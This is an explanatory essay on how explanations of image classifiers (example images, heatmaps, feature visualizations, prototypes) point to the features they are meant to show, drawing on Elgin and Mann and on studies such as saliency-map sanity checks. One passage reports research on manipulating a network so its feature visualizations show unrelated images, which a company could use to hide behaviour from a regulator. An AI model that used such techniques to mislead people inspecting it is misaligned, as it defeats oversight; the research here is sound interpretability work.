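# How explanations of image classifiers point to the features they are meant to show

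## Why a viewer can miss what an explanation shows

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image to one of a set of classes. For example, a classifier might label a scan of a handwritten numeral as "7" or a photograph of a bird as "robin". Researchers have built classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and autonomous vehicles need them to categorise what is on the road, so it can matter a good deal why an image received its label.

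The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks. They learn their rules in training, which adjusts their internal numbers step by step until their answers mostly match the labels on a large collection of pictures. For a new image, a network computes one score per class, called the class output, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A unit is any component between the image and the scores that has a measurable activation, which is the strength of its response to an image. It may be a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image), or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many.

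Even experts cannot tell from these numbers why an image was classified as it was. The field of explainable AI (XAI) provides explanations, which for image classifiers are often images themselves. Example images are photographs that are typical of a class or that activate a chosen unit especially strongly. A heatmap, or saliency map, shows how much each region of an image contributed to the classifier's output. A counterfactual image is a version of an image changed just enough to change the output. A feature visualization is a computer-generated image designed to activate a chosen unit or class output as strongly as possible.

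Suppose someone wants to know why a classifier labels certain pictures "robin", and is shown a photograph that the classifier scores very highly for that class. It shows a robin with a reddish breast, perched side-on against green foliage. The score could depend on the colour of the breast, the rounded shape of the bird, the pose or the leaves, and the viewer cannot tell which from this photograph because it has all of these features. Each possibility leads to different predictions about other pictures. If the classifier relies on the colour, it should still recognise a robin on snow, and it may also label some other red-breasted bird "robin". If it relies on the foliage, it will miss the robin on snow and may well give the label to a sparrow in a hedge.

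When an explanation consists of a row of robin photographs, viewers rarely notice that the photographs could show more than one feature, because they rely on what they know about birds. The philosopher Sara Mann (2024) warns in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* that this habit is especially risky with classifiers. Viewers will probably assume that the photographs illustrate some trait of the bird, but the model may have learned to respond to a watermark, a type of background or some other property that tends to accompany robins and that viewers do not see.

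### How a picture comes to be an example of something

Even before image classifiers existed, a customer looking at a tailor's swatch had to work out which of its countless features it was meant to display. *Making Manifest*, by the philosopher Catherine Elgin (2011), builds on Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) to give a theory of how such samples work, centred on exemplification. Something exemplifies a feature if it both has the feature and refers to it, as a paint sample does with its colour.

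To exemplify a feature, a thing must have it. A swatch of seersucker, for instance, cannot exemplify herringbone tweed. This requirement separates examples from stand-ins. A pencil can represent a robin by simple agreement, as Mann notes, but it can exemplify the red of a robin's breast only if it is that red. With an image classifier, the relevant features belong to images, not birds. Strictly, the photograph has a patch of pixels that corresponds to a reddish breast. The class is also a class of images, and it contains whatever images the classifier assigns to it, even when the classifier is wrong about the bird.

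Something can have a feature without being an example of it. In *Understanding*, Elgin (1993) contrasts a can of house paint spilled on a rug with Jackson Pollock's painting *Number One*. Both are instances of how thick and sticky paint is, and the spill is if anything the more vivid one, but only the painting is an example of these features, because the spill does not refer to them. When a photograph is used to explain a classifier, the context normally supplies this reference. The photograph answers a question about the class "robin", for instance, or has that label underneath. In another setting, Mann observes, a picture of a robin on a birch tree might be an example of "birch" and of nothing else. The label settles which class the picture is an example of, but it does not tell the viewer which features put the picture in that class.

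By referring to a feature, an example also stands for other things that have it. A swatch refers directly to its pattern and indirectly to every other piece of cloth with that pattern. Elgin says that an example "typifies" a set when it exemplifies a feature that all and only the members of the set have. This is why examples are useful. If the robin photograph exemplifies a reddish breast, it stands for all images with a reddish breast, and a viewer who grasps that has learned something about images she hasn't seen.

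Exemplification is also selective, since no example can exemplify all its features at once. The swatch is square and frayed at the edges, but it is not normally used as an example of squareness or fraying. The most noticeable features need not be the ones exemplified. Elgin describes a manufacturing procedure whose most obvious feature is its noise, but what it exemplifies to a safety inspector is a barely detectable vulnerability to sabotage. In the robin photograph, the foliage may fill most of the frame, but that is no reason to think the explanation is or isn't about foliage.

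So someone has to interpret the example. According to *Making Manifest*, the interpreter must decide along which dimensions it exemplifies, and how specifically. The same swatch can be an example of herringbone as opposed to houndstooth check, of one particular brown and blue herringbone, or of a ridiculous fabric for an evening gown. In *Exemplification*, Elgin imagines a naturalist pointing to a plant in a field. It might be an example of goldenrod, of an indigenous plant, of a colour, or of a flower that could prompt a sneeze. Even companions who know the topic is goldenrod may not know how much another plant can differ in colour and shape and still count. Likewise, "reddish breast" in the robin photograph might mean this exact orange-red, any warm colour on the front of a bird, or any warm patch near the middle of the picture.

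The intended feature is the one that the explanation is supposed to show, and corresponds to what Elgin calls the exemplified feature. An incidental feature is one that the picture has but that the explanation is not about. Elgin's word for this, as Mann reports from the book *True Enough* (2017), is "inert". A marker is anything that someone draws on or beside a picture to help the viewer find a feature, such as an arrow, an outline or a coloured overlay. Elgin calls such additions "scaffolding". For example, the small arrows in a field guide to birds help the reader find a trait but are not themselves traits of the bird.

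Elgin denies that the maker's intention settles what a thing exemplifies. Van Gogh wanted his *Bedroom* to exemplify repose, but on her reading it exemplifies a feverish agitation. The physicists Michelson and Morley designed their experiment to show the drift of the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and it came to exemplify the ether's absence. Textor (2008) agrees that there seems to be a phenomenon to capture, but finds several flaws in Goodman's account, which underlies Elgin's, and offers an alternative inspired by Paul Grice's work on how people communicate. On either view, someone who makes an explanation cannot get the photograph to show the breast colour just by wanting it to.

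### Why paint cards are easy to read

Paint companies have solved this problem for colour by printing sample cards. A nuclear reactor gives off a distinctive, brilliant blue light under water, but Elgin remarks that a manufacturer would be ill advised to send customers to see one when they are choosing paint. A sample card is durable and easy to get hold of, and it has no other striking features to distract customers from the colour.

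Paint cards solve this problem partly through how they are made and partly through a convention that customers already know. According to Elgin, the convention works because it presupposes an audience with one well-defined interest, choosing house paint from the colours on offer. The same card could also exemplify a current taste for rich colours or, if the chips peel off, the company's sloppy workmanship, but customers ignore these because they know what paint cards are for. Where there is no such convention, Elgin holds that interpreters have precedents and rules of thumb but no fixed rules.

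A robin photograph used as an explanation was taken for some other purpose, and it contains many things besides the feature it is meant to show. There is also no established practice of disregarding the leaves that a newcomer could learn.

Elgin borrows a comparison from Goodman, between an electrocardiogram and a drawing by Hokusai, that shows how much conventions affect what a viewer looks for. The line on the paper might be the same in both. In the drawing, its thickness, its colour and even the weave of the paper may all matter, and connoisseurs can disagree about them endlessly. In the electrocardiogram, only the shape and rhythm of the wave matter, to a fixed precision, and cardiologists have agreed on this before they look. Elgin argues that endless disagreement about what a piece of music exemplifies is no defect in the music, but if scientists never agree on what an experiment exemplifies,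 that is strong evidence that the experiment is flawed. It seems fair to hold explanations of classifiers to the scientific standard, and to count it against the explanation, not the viewers, when competent viewers cannot agree on which feature a picture shows.

Elgin calls the work that makes an example readable "stage setting". It can mean removing something, as when a scientist distils water before using it to exemplify electrical conductivity, because with ordinary rainwater nobody could tell whether the current was due to the water or to the impurities. It can also mean adding something, as when a biologist stains a slide to bring out a contrast. Or it can mean setting one thing beside another, as when a choreographer who has no words for a movement performs it, then performs a similar but wrong one, and says "this, not that". For pictures, a cue is anything that someone adds to the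 image, removes from it or sets beside it to show which feature is intended.

There is good reason to remove an incidental feature where possible instead of asking the viewer to overlook it. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, appeals to Grice's maxim that a speaker should not give more information than the purpose requires. Her example is a long equation for the behaviour of gases, in which only the first few terms matter in some settings. If a teacher presents the whole equation and says that the later terms make no difference here, the audience will wonder why they were included. In the same way, the presence of leaves in a picture suggests that they matter.

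Stage setting can also mislead. Textbook diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show a long, narrow ellipse, although the two axes of the real orbit are almost equal. Elgin defends the diagrams on the grounds that they exemplify only the property of being elliptical, and are correct when read that way. The exaggeration makes the shape easier to see, but a pupil who does not know to ignore the proportions will be badly mistaken about the solar system.

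### Which feature, and which images

To understand an explanation, a viewer must identify both the intended feature and the set of images it applies to. A viewer can get either one right and the other wrong.

Elgin's examples come from sampling. A mining inspector draws air from a shaft and measures the proportion of carbon monoxide in it. The instrument leaves no doubt about that proportion, but it is uncertain whether the sample represents the air in the whole mine or only the air at that depth. Similarly, it can be uncertain whose opinions a poll represents. To say that it represents everyone who shares the opinions voiced is, as Elgin puts it, "true, safe, and uninformative." To say that it represents likely voters is useful but risky, and the risk depends on how well the pollster designed the poll.

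Saying that the robin photograph stands for all images with a reddish breast is safe but uninformative, because the viewer wants to know how those images relate to the ones that the classifier calls "robin". According to Mann, images with a reddish breast and face might be all of the images in that class, the typical ones, or only a minority. The viewer usually cannot tell which from the picture alone, because the answer depends on how someone chose or produced it. If a procedure selected the photograph as typical of the class, the viewer can draw conclusions about typical robin images. If the same photograph comes with a heatmap that explains this one classification, she learns about this picture and perhaps some similar ones, though it is often hard to say how similar they must be. Two explanations can therefore look almost alike but support quite different conclusions, so the explanation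 method needs to make its scope clear.

What a viewer learns from an explanation depends heavily on background assumptions. In another of Elgin's cases, scientists give mice massive doses of bisphenol-A, a chemical in plastics, to find out whether it causes cancer. They apply the result to mammals in general and to ordinary doses because they assume that mice are like other mammals in the relevant respects and that a large dose over a short time resembles a small one over a long time. If those assumptions are wrong, so is their reading of the result, even if the experiment was done carefully. Mann singles out a similar assumption among people who look at explanations of classifiers, which is that the machine sorts pictures the way they would. A viewer who believes this about the robin classifier will take the feature to be breast colour and the set to be all robins, and nothing in the photograph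 will correct her on either point.

### Samples and exemplars

Mann applies this theory to explainable AI. She focuses on understanding why a given classifier assigns certain images to a certain class. On her account, someone who understands this can reason about similar and hypothetical cases, and so can judge whether a new image would belong to the class. An example gives viewers this ability if they recognise both the feature it exemplifies and the set it typifies. If they get either wrong, they apply the wrong lesson to new images, and the explanation has produced a misunderstanding.

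A viewer's understanding will be partial in any case, because a modern classifier uses far more features than a person could survey, and one picture can show only some of them. In Mann's example, a single robin cannot have upperparts that are grey, olive and brown at once, but three pictures can show one colour each. At some point more pictures stop helping, so the producer has to select which features to show. The obvious candidates are those that influence the classification most, although a particular inquiry may call for others.

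Mann uses the example of a beginner learning how birdwatchers recognise a species to show how much depends on the choice of picture. The beginner first finds a photograph of an atypical specimen among several other birds. She recognises none of them and does not know that the specimen is atypical. She then finds a field guide drawing of a typical specimen, which emphasises its characteristic traits and omits unspecific details. The drawing is clearly better for teaching her. Roger Tory Peterson, the ornithologist whose guides set the pattern for the genre, also preferred drawings. He considered a photograph "a record of a fleeting instant" that depended on light, angle and luck, whereas an artist could remove clutter and show the marks of a species as clearly as possible.

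The drawing is less accurate than the photograph in many respects, but this need not count against it. Elgin (2010) explains in *Telling Instances* that an example may differ from what it represents in any respect that it does not exemplify. The flat wash of colour on a drawn robin is harmless as long as viewers don't take it to show what the feathers look like.

Mann calls an example a "sample" if viewers can easily misread it, and an "exemplar" if someone has chosen or made it so that they read it correctly. (Elgin uses "exemplar" more widely, for anything that exemplifies.) The difference is one of degree and depends on how much stage setting the example still needs. A photograph can be clear enough to be an exemplar, so the distinction is not the same as the one between photographs and artificial images. After reviewing existing methods, Mann concludes that most of them explain with samples.

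She gives exemplars five desirable properties:

1. They point up the intended feature. For the robin, an arrow to the breast might do this, or a comparison with a red-breasted flycatcher.
2. They disregard incidental features, preferably by omission. Some cannot go, since any picture has some colour and a beak has to point somewhere, and these need other treatment, such as an instruction to the viewer.
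3. Their scope of application is clear. Mann's case is a skin-cancer classifier whose training pictures came mostly from light-skinned people. An image that typifies its "melanoma" class need not represent how it behaves on darker skin, and users may need to be aware of that.
4. The features they show are relevant in the context, which varies with the audience, the stakes and the question.
5. The features are intelligible, in the sense that a person can find them again in new images. They need not be familiar. Some units respond where an image passes from fine detail to smooth areas, which is nothing that people consciously use to sort objects, but they can make sense of it once they see it.

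Emphasizing the feature and playing down the rest help the viewer see which feature the explanation is about, and one device often does both. A clear scope tells her which images the explanation holds for. The feature has to be relevant and intelligible, and it has to be chosen before any work on the picture.

Mann requires that the example exemplify features the classifier uses, so faithfulness, which means showing what the classifier actually relies on, is not a separate item on the list. It still deserves separate attention, because an explanation can be clear without being faithful. Mann's example of a misleading picture is a robin with a blue breast and face. Such a picture could meet every demand of good design, and it would mislead exactly those viewers who read it as its maker hoped.

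Mann's argument is conceptual, and she reports no experiment in which people study a sample or an exemplar and then try to predict a classifier's output. The comparison with field guides makes her claim plausible, but Peterson was defending his own craft, and his readers were learning to recognise birds, about which ornithologists already knew a great deal. Mann also grants that ordinary photographs of class members may work well enough in many cases. The idea that exemplars lead more viewers to the right feature is best treated as a hypothesis.

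This hypothesis at least has clear practical implications, because the producer of an explanation can add specific cues to the robin photograph. The producer can choose a method that already helps point to the feature, as a heatmap does, or mark the breast. They can add a second picture for contrast, either of a similar bird or of the same robin with its breast recoloured until the classifier changes its answer. They can also blur or cut away the foliage, name the feature in a caption, and explain how to read the picture and how far to generalise from it. But each cue also adds something that a viewer may misread. An outline round the breast, for instance, encloses a colour, a texture and a shape without showing which of them the classifier uses.

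## Settling which feature to show

Before adding a cue to the robin photograph, whoever produces the explanation has to know what question the picture should answer and for whom. They also need evidence that the classifier uses the feature the cue will point to.

### The question, the scope and the viewer

People who ask why a classifier answered "robin" may want to know why it gave that label to a particular photograph, why it gives the label to the images it does (the question Mann concentrates on), or what a certain unit inside the network detects. The answers can differ even for the same picture. For example, breast colour may explain most of the classifier's "robin" labels, but head shape may explain the label for a photograph in which leaves hide the breast. A unit that responds strongly to that photograph may detect something else, such as thin twigs, and have almost no influence on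 the label.

XAI researchers call an explanation local if it covers one image and its close neighbours, and global if it describes how the classifier behaves in general. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that global techniques can also describe a subgroup of images that share certain attributes, such as robins in snow.

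The producer must also decide how the feature should relate to the label. A reddish breast might be enough for the label "robin" even if the classifier also recognises robins from behind, where no breast is visible. The colour is then sufficient but not necessary, and a viewer who thinks it is necessary will wrongly expect the classifier to miss those robins.

Which feature is worth showing depends on what the viewer wants to do. A developer looking for faults needs to see a watermark that misleads the classifier, even if it affects few images. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust a bird identification app may need just enough to predict what it will do in typical cases. Someone who hopes to get a decision changed needs to see features she can alter. If a classifier rejects her passport photograph, for example, she can change the lighting but not the shape of her face.

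Some viewers should not see certain features. Mann's example is a Google app that labelled photographs of Black people "gorilla". The engineers needed to know what caused this, but she warns that a picture made to show the cause could harm people who see it.

### Why the feature must matter to the classifier

Suppose the producer outlines the robin's breast, but the classifier relies on the leaves. The outline will make a viewer confident in the wrong feature, when without it she might have stayed unsure or even considered the leaves.

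This mistake is easy to make because the wrong feature can seem like the better explanation. Bjøru and colleagues note that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it matches what they expected. A producer who picks the explanation that seems clearest will therefore tend to pick one that confirms existing beliefs.

Some explanation methods trace the classifier's computation, using its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations to work out how the score depends on the image. Others supply a plausible account of the output. For instance, someone might show the photograph and its label to an ornithologist, or to a second AI model, and ask why this is a robin. The answer would probably mention the breast, which is a good reason to call the bird a robin, but the ornithologist would give the same answer if the classifier had relied on a watermark. Her account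 is worth testing because it may still be correct, but her knowledge of birds is not evidence of which feature the classifier used.

### Randomising the weights

One way to expose an explanation that doesn't depend on the classifier is to damage the classifier and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test for heatmaps:

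1. Compute the heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap for the same image again.
3. Work down through the network in this way until all of its weights are random.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original, by eye and with a measure such as rank correlation, which is high when two maps put the pixels in nearly the same order of importance.

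A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds. If its heatmap still looks like the trained network's, neither heatmap can show what the trained network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of the Inception v3 network in 17 stages and illustrated the results with a picture of a junco, a small songbird. Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the class output is to each pixel, changed as the weights did, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which marks broader regions. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, barely changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, failed in the same way.

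Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, which both multiply a gradient by the image's pixel values, gave mixed results. After several stages of randomisation, the junco was still recognisable in their maps, but the signs, which separate pixels that count for the class from those that count against it, no longer matched those in the original maps. These methods do use the weights, but much of what a viewer sees in their maps comes directly from the photograph.

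Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which picks out sharp boundaries in an image without using a classifier. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to this output. An edge detector would trace the robin quite neatly, and a viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the bird could easily take the outline as confirmation.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. They argue that a heatmap for a CT scan cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses if it looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses. Guided Backpropagation also failed this test, because it still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant.

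Later work complicated these verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to label only one of them. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. When a photograph has only one prominent object, the maps of both the trained and the random network may have little else to highlight. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticized the procedure.

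Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of network, found little similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The check doesn't support that conclusion, because a heatmap of meaningless speckles calculated from the weights would also change when the weights did. Failing the check can be a reason to reject a method for a given task, but passing it doesn't show that the highlighted region matters.

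### Changing the feature and measuring the output

A more direct check is to alter the feature itself. For the robin's breast, the producer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect some images that the classifier labels "robin" and some of other birds that it does not.
2. Recolour the breast grey in the robin images and red in the others, leaving everything else alone.
3. Run the original and edited versions through the classifier and record how the score for "robin" changes.
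4. Repeat this with a similar edit elsewhere, such as recolouring a patch of leaves of the same size, to find out whether any edit would have had the same effect.

Editing one feature at a time separates the effect of a robin's red breast on the classifier from the effect of the green leaves around it. Unedited photographs can't replace this test, because robins with visible red breasts may also tend to sit among green leaves.

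If greying the breast lowers the score, the colour contributed to it in those images. Reddening the breasts of other birds tests whether the colour is sufficient, which is what Bjøru and colleagues measure. They use a quantity from the theory of causation called the probability of sufficiency. Let *v* be 1 if the image has the feature and *w* be 1 if the classifier gives the label. The probability of sufficiency is then

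P(*w* = 1 after setting *v* to 1 | *v* = 0, *w* = 0).

This is the probability that adding the feature to an image with neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. If reddening the breasts in images of 100 other birds changed the classifier's answer to "robin" for 60 of them, the estimate would be 0.6.

This check depends on the quality of the edit. Recolouring can leave a hard border or an unnatural texture, and the classifier may respond to that instead. It can also be unclear what "everything else" should include, such as whether the hair should turn grey when someone edits a face to look older. Bjøru and colleagues tried their method on classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their framework requires an explicit model of which attributes cause which others, and its results hold only under that model's assumptions.

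Bjøru and colleagues describe TCAV, a method by Kim and colleagues (2018) that does not require editing pictures. It looks for a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept such as "striped", then calculates the share of images for which a tiny step in that direction would raise the score for a class such as "zebra". The result is informative only if the direction corresponds to stripes, and a tiny step may not have the same effect as adding a whole pattern.

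### When a feature visualization shows something else

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that feature visualizations can display something unrelated to how a network processes ordinary images. This can happen even though a procedure generates them from the network itself, which seems to avoid the problem of incidental features.

They started with a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts. They then trained a small detector to distinguish photographs from feature visualizations, which was easy because the visualization procedure starts from random noise and its images never look like photographs. Finally, they added a unit that copies the feather unit when the detector detects a photograph and the donut unit when it doesn't. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. With a small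 modification, they could make a unit's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*. When they manipulated the visualizations of a network's entire last layer, its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Another method from Geirhos and colleagues, which needs no detector, exploits the fact that feature visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. It adds a component that stays inactive until the activation is very high. With this method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a network yield nearly identical visualizations without reducing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from a regulator, though they think this may rarely be plausible.

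The researchers also examined a network that nobody had manipulated. They reasoned that a good visualization of "cat" should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, however, the activations from visualizations and photographs of the same class were only about as similar as those from photographs of different classes. The similarity increased only in the last third. The visualization therefore seems to activate the "cat" output largely through different units than photographs do, so what it depicts may not be what the network detects in a photograph.

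There is also a mathematical reason for caution. A feature visualization shows, at best, where a unit's activation peaks, and knowing a function's peak gives very little information about its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without strong assumptions about the network, even perfect knowledge of the highest and lowest points cannot guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Visualizations may still be informative in practice, and they consider them useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a conclusion. If a visualization of "robin" is full of orange patches, the producer has good reason to test breast colour but shouldn't outline the breast until the test is done.

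### Are the features too foreign to show?

One objection to these explanations is that classifiers may rely on features that people cannot grasp. The main evidence comes from adversarial images, which are designed to make a classifier go wrong. Some are photographs with changes too slight to notice, and others look like meaningless patterns. If a classifier confidently labels coloured static "robin", it is hard to see what feature the producer of an explanation could point to.

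Mann replies that it is too early to give up on modern classifiers. She cites Bau and colleagues (2020), who found units that match familiar concepts such as "snow", "house" and "oven", although she grants that many units do not. She also cites experiments in which people guessed how a classifier had labelled adversarial images.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports experiments in which people tried to match images to a classifier's labels. In the first, participants saw 48 strange patterns, each with the classifier's label and a label drawn at random from the other patterns. They chose the classifier's label 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Even when participants had to choose among all 48 labels, 88 per cent did better than chance. In another experiment, participants saw eight squares of what looked like television static and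 had to find the one that the classifier had given a particular label, such as "robin". Over the whole task, 81 per cent did better than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much weaker agreement. In the task with 48 labels, a participant could count as beating chance after matching the classifier on just two images. By that method, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would also appear to agree with it. On average, participants matched the classifier on about 10 per cent of the images, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. Much of the agreement came from a few images, including one that looked like a chain-link fence.

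Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments. A bright orange curve that the classifier called "volcano" now appeared with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also suggest a glowing curve. Participants given such alternatives agreed with the classifier 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while those given random alternatives agreed 49.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was at chance for a set of static-like images that the researchers generated themselves. These results suggest that many of the earlier participants had used rough cues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later reported, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), that slight manipulations also affect people, but people may be influenced by a feature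 without being able to recognise it.

The experiments therefore support Mann less than she hoped. They also address a slightly different question, since participants had to guess a label and nobody asked them which feature had led to it. But Dujmović and colleagues also observe that classifiers often rely on things people can see but ignore, which helps her case. They mention networks trained on pictures in which a single pixel revealed the class. The networks learned to use that pixel and disregarded everything else. No viewer would think of this unprompted, but anyone could check for the pixel once someone had pointed it out.

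No arrow or outline will make a feature recognisable if it is spread over thousands of imperceptible changes. Mann accepts this, and adds that other kinds of explanation would probably fail too. The producer should then say that the feature cannot be shown, rather than show the nearest familiar one in its place.

### Does a good example presuppose understanding?

The other objection is that choosing a good example requires the very understanding that the example is supposed to give. An ornithologist can point out the marks of a robin because she knows them, but a producer who doesn't yet know how the classifier works seems unable to do the same.

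Mann answers that examples can pass on what an expert already knows, in which case it is no problem that the expert knew it first. She adds that examples can also give experts new understanding, and cites Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who used feature visualizations to learn what each of a network's roughly 10,000 neurons responds to. She thinks this works as long as the methods are good enough, which people can ensure by relying on suitable procedures and previous knowledge.

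The results of Geirhos and colleagues make that condition harder to meet, because they imply that feature visualizations are guaranteed to be reliable only if we already know a great deal about the network. The objection would be strong if visualizations were our only source of knowledge about a classifier.

The producer of an explanation can test a guess about which feature matters by editing that feature and measuring the change in the classifier's output. They must be able to recognise a bird's reddish breast and recolour it, but they don't need to know beforehand whether the classifier uses the colour. If the guess is wrong and the edit is clean, the score will hardly change. The guess has to come from elsewhere, because nobody will think of removing a watermark unless they suspect it matters. A feature visualization or a row of example images can suggest what to test, though neither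 is proof.

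## Choosing a method by how it points

Suppose edits to the photograph have shown that the classifier relies on the colour of the robin's breast. The producer still has to show this to a viewer, and explanation methods differ a good deal in how much they help. Some only pick out photographs, and the viewer has to work out what they have in common. Others provide a marker or a contrast. The producer has to add any missing cues by hand, so it helps to know in advance which cues a method lacks.

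Mann sorts the methods she reviews into those that present several real members of a class, those that highlight influential areas within one real image, and those that generate an artificial image. She more briefly discusses counterfactual methods, which can supply contrasts, and concept-based methods, which can supply words.

### Selecting real images

When an explanation consists of unaltered photographs, the choice of photographs is the only cue to which feature they are meant to show. This can still help a viewer, because a feature that varies from one photograph to the next is unlikely to be the intended one. If one robin faces left and the next faces right, the viewer can probably ignore the pose.

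A prototype is an image that represents many others in its class. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, wanted to give specialists a short list of examples that would convey what a large collection is like. Every image should have a prototype of its own class nearby and no prototype of another class nearby, and there should be as few prototypes as possible. "Nearby" means within a fixed distance, on whatever measure of difference suits the data. Their preferred algorithm builds the list one image at a time. For each candidate, it calculates

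gain = images of the class newly within range − images of other classes within range − λ

where λ is a small charge for adding a prototype. For example, a robin photograph with 12 unrepresented robins and 3 flycatchers within range would have a gain of 9 − λ. The algorithm adds the candidate with the largest gain, then repeats the calculation until no candidate has a positive gain.

Bien and Tibshirani tried this on 7,291 small scans of handwritten digits from US postal codes. The prototypes for "7" included some with a serif and some without, but none that looked too much like a "1". The collection had roughly as many "1"s as "0"s, but the algorithm chose many more prototypes for "0" because people write it in more ways. A viewer can see from these prototypes how much a "7" can vary, but not which strokes make it a "7".

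### Prototypes and criticisms

A short list of typical images, or prototypes, leaves out the unusual ones. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) therefore adds criticisms, images that the prototypes represent poorly. Its method, MMD-critic, is named after the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two collections differ.

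MMD-critic uses a similarity function *k*, which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as images become less alike. Given a collection of *n* images *x*, it looks for *m* prototypes *p* that maximise

F = (2 / *nm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) − (1 / *m*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ).

The first term is twice the average similarity between the collection and the prototypes, so it rewards prototypes that resemble many images. The second is the average similarity among the prototypes, counting each one's similarity to itself, so it penalises repetition. Maximising F is equivalent to minimising the squared MMD between the prototypes and the collection. Comparing every possible set would take too long, so the search described in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the image that reduces the discrepancy most.

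To find criticisms, MMD-critic calculates for each remaining image

*w*(*x*) = (1 / *n*) Σᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) − (1 / *m*) Σⱼ *k*(*x*, *p*ⱼ).

This is the image's average similarity to the whole collection minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means the prototypes under-represent images like this one, and a large negative value means they over-represent them. The method selects images with large positive or negative values as criticisms, and an additional term favours criticisms that differ from one another.

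For example, the producer might want two prototypes from six photographs of robins: three among leaves, two on snow and one in flight. Photographs with the same setting have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. Two photographs of robins among leaves score 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07. One among leaves and one on snow score 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30, the best score for any pair. With those as prototypes, *w* is 0.03 for each of the other two robins among leaves, −0.08 for the other robin on snow and 0.15 for the robin in flight, which therefore becomes the criticism.

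Kim and colleagues tried the method on photographs of dog breeds, where the criticisms included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture. They also ran a pilot study in which people assigned a new photograph to one of six groups. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the results in slides with the same title as the paper. Participants were right 87.5 per cent of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone, 55 per cent with the same number of randomly chosen images, and 56 per cent with a much larger set of unselected images. One participant said that the criticisms "made it easier to locate the defining features" in the typical images, which suggests that an unusual picture can act as a weak contrast. But there were only four participants, and the results varied widely. The task also tested what participants had learned about groups of animals, not how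 a classifier recognises those animals.

### Influential and top-activating images

An influential training image is one that had a large effect on what the classifier learned. A developer could measure this effect by retraining the classifier without the image and recording how its outputs change. Retraining for every image is rarely practical, so Koh and Liang (2017) estimate the effect with a mathematical approximation called the influence function.

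An influential image need not be typical of its class, though Mann treats influence as another way to find typical members. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, locate prototypes where the images of a class are densely packed, whereas an influential image changes the boundary between classes. A blurred, mislabelled flycatcher could strongly influence the "robin" class and still illustrate it poorly. *AIDE* (2024) presents a method that selects influential images to suit the viewer's purpose, which may be to interpret a correct answer, investigate a wrong one or clarify an ambiguous one. For contrast, the method includes both images that support the answer and images that oppose it.

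To explain a unit, researchers often show the photographs that activate it most strongly. They run a large collection through the network, record the unit's activation for each photograph and keep those with the highest activations. These can give a narrow picture of the unit. Even if the top nine photographs all show red breasts, the unit may respond almost as strongly to brick walls, and viewers would discover this only if the researchers also included photographs from further down the ranking.

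### What a row of typical robins leaves open

Suppose the classifier relies on green foliage instead of the bird, and 90 per cent of the photographs it labels "robin" contain foliage. If the producer picks five of these photographs at random, the chance that all five contain foliage is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. A method that favours typical images makes this more likely.

The viewer now sees five red-breasted robins in different poses, all among leaves. She can rule out the pose because it varies, but the breast and the leaves appear in every picture. Since she knows about birds, she will probably conclude that the feature is the breast, and more pictures of the same kind will only make her more confident. Poché and colleagues give a simpler example with two objects that are both red and round. A person may think their colour makes them similar although the model is using their shape.

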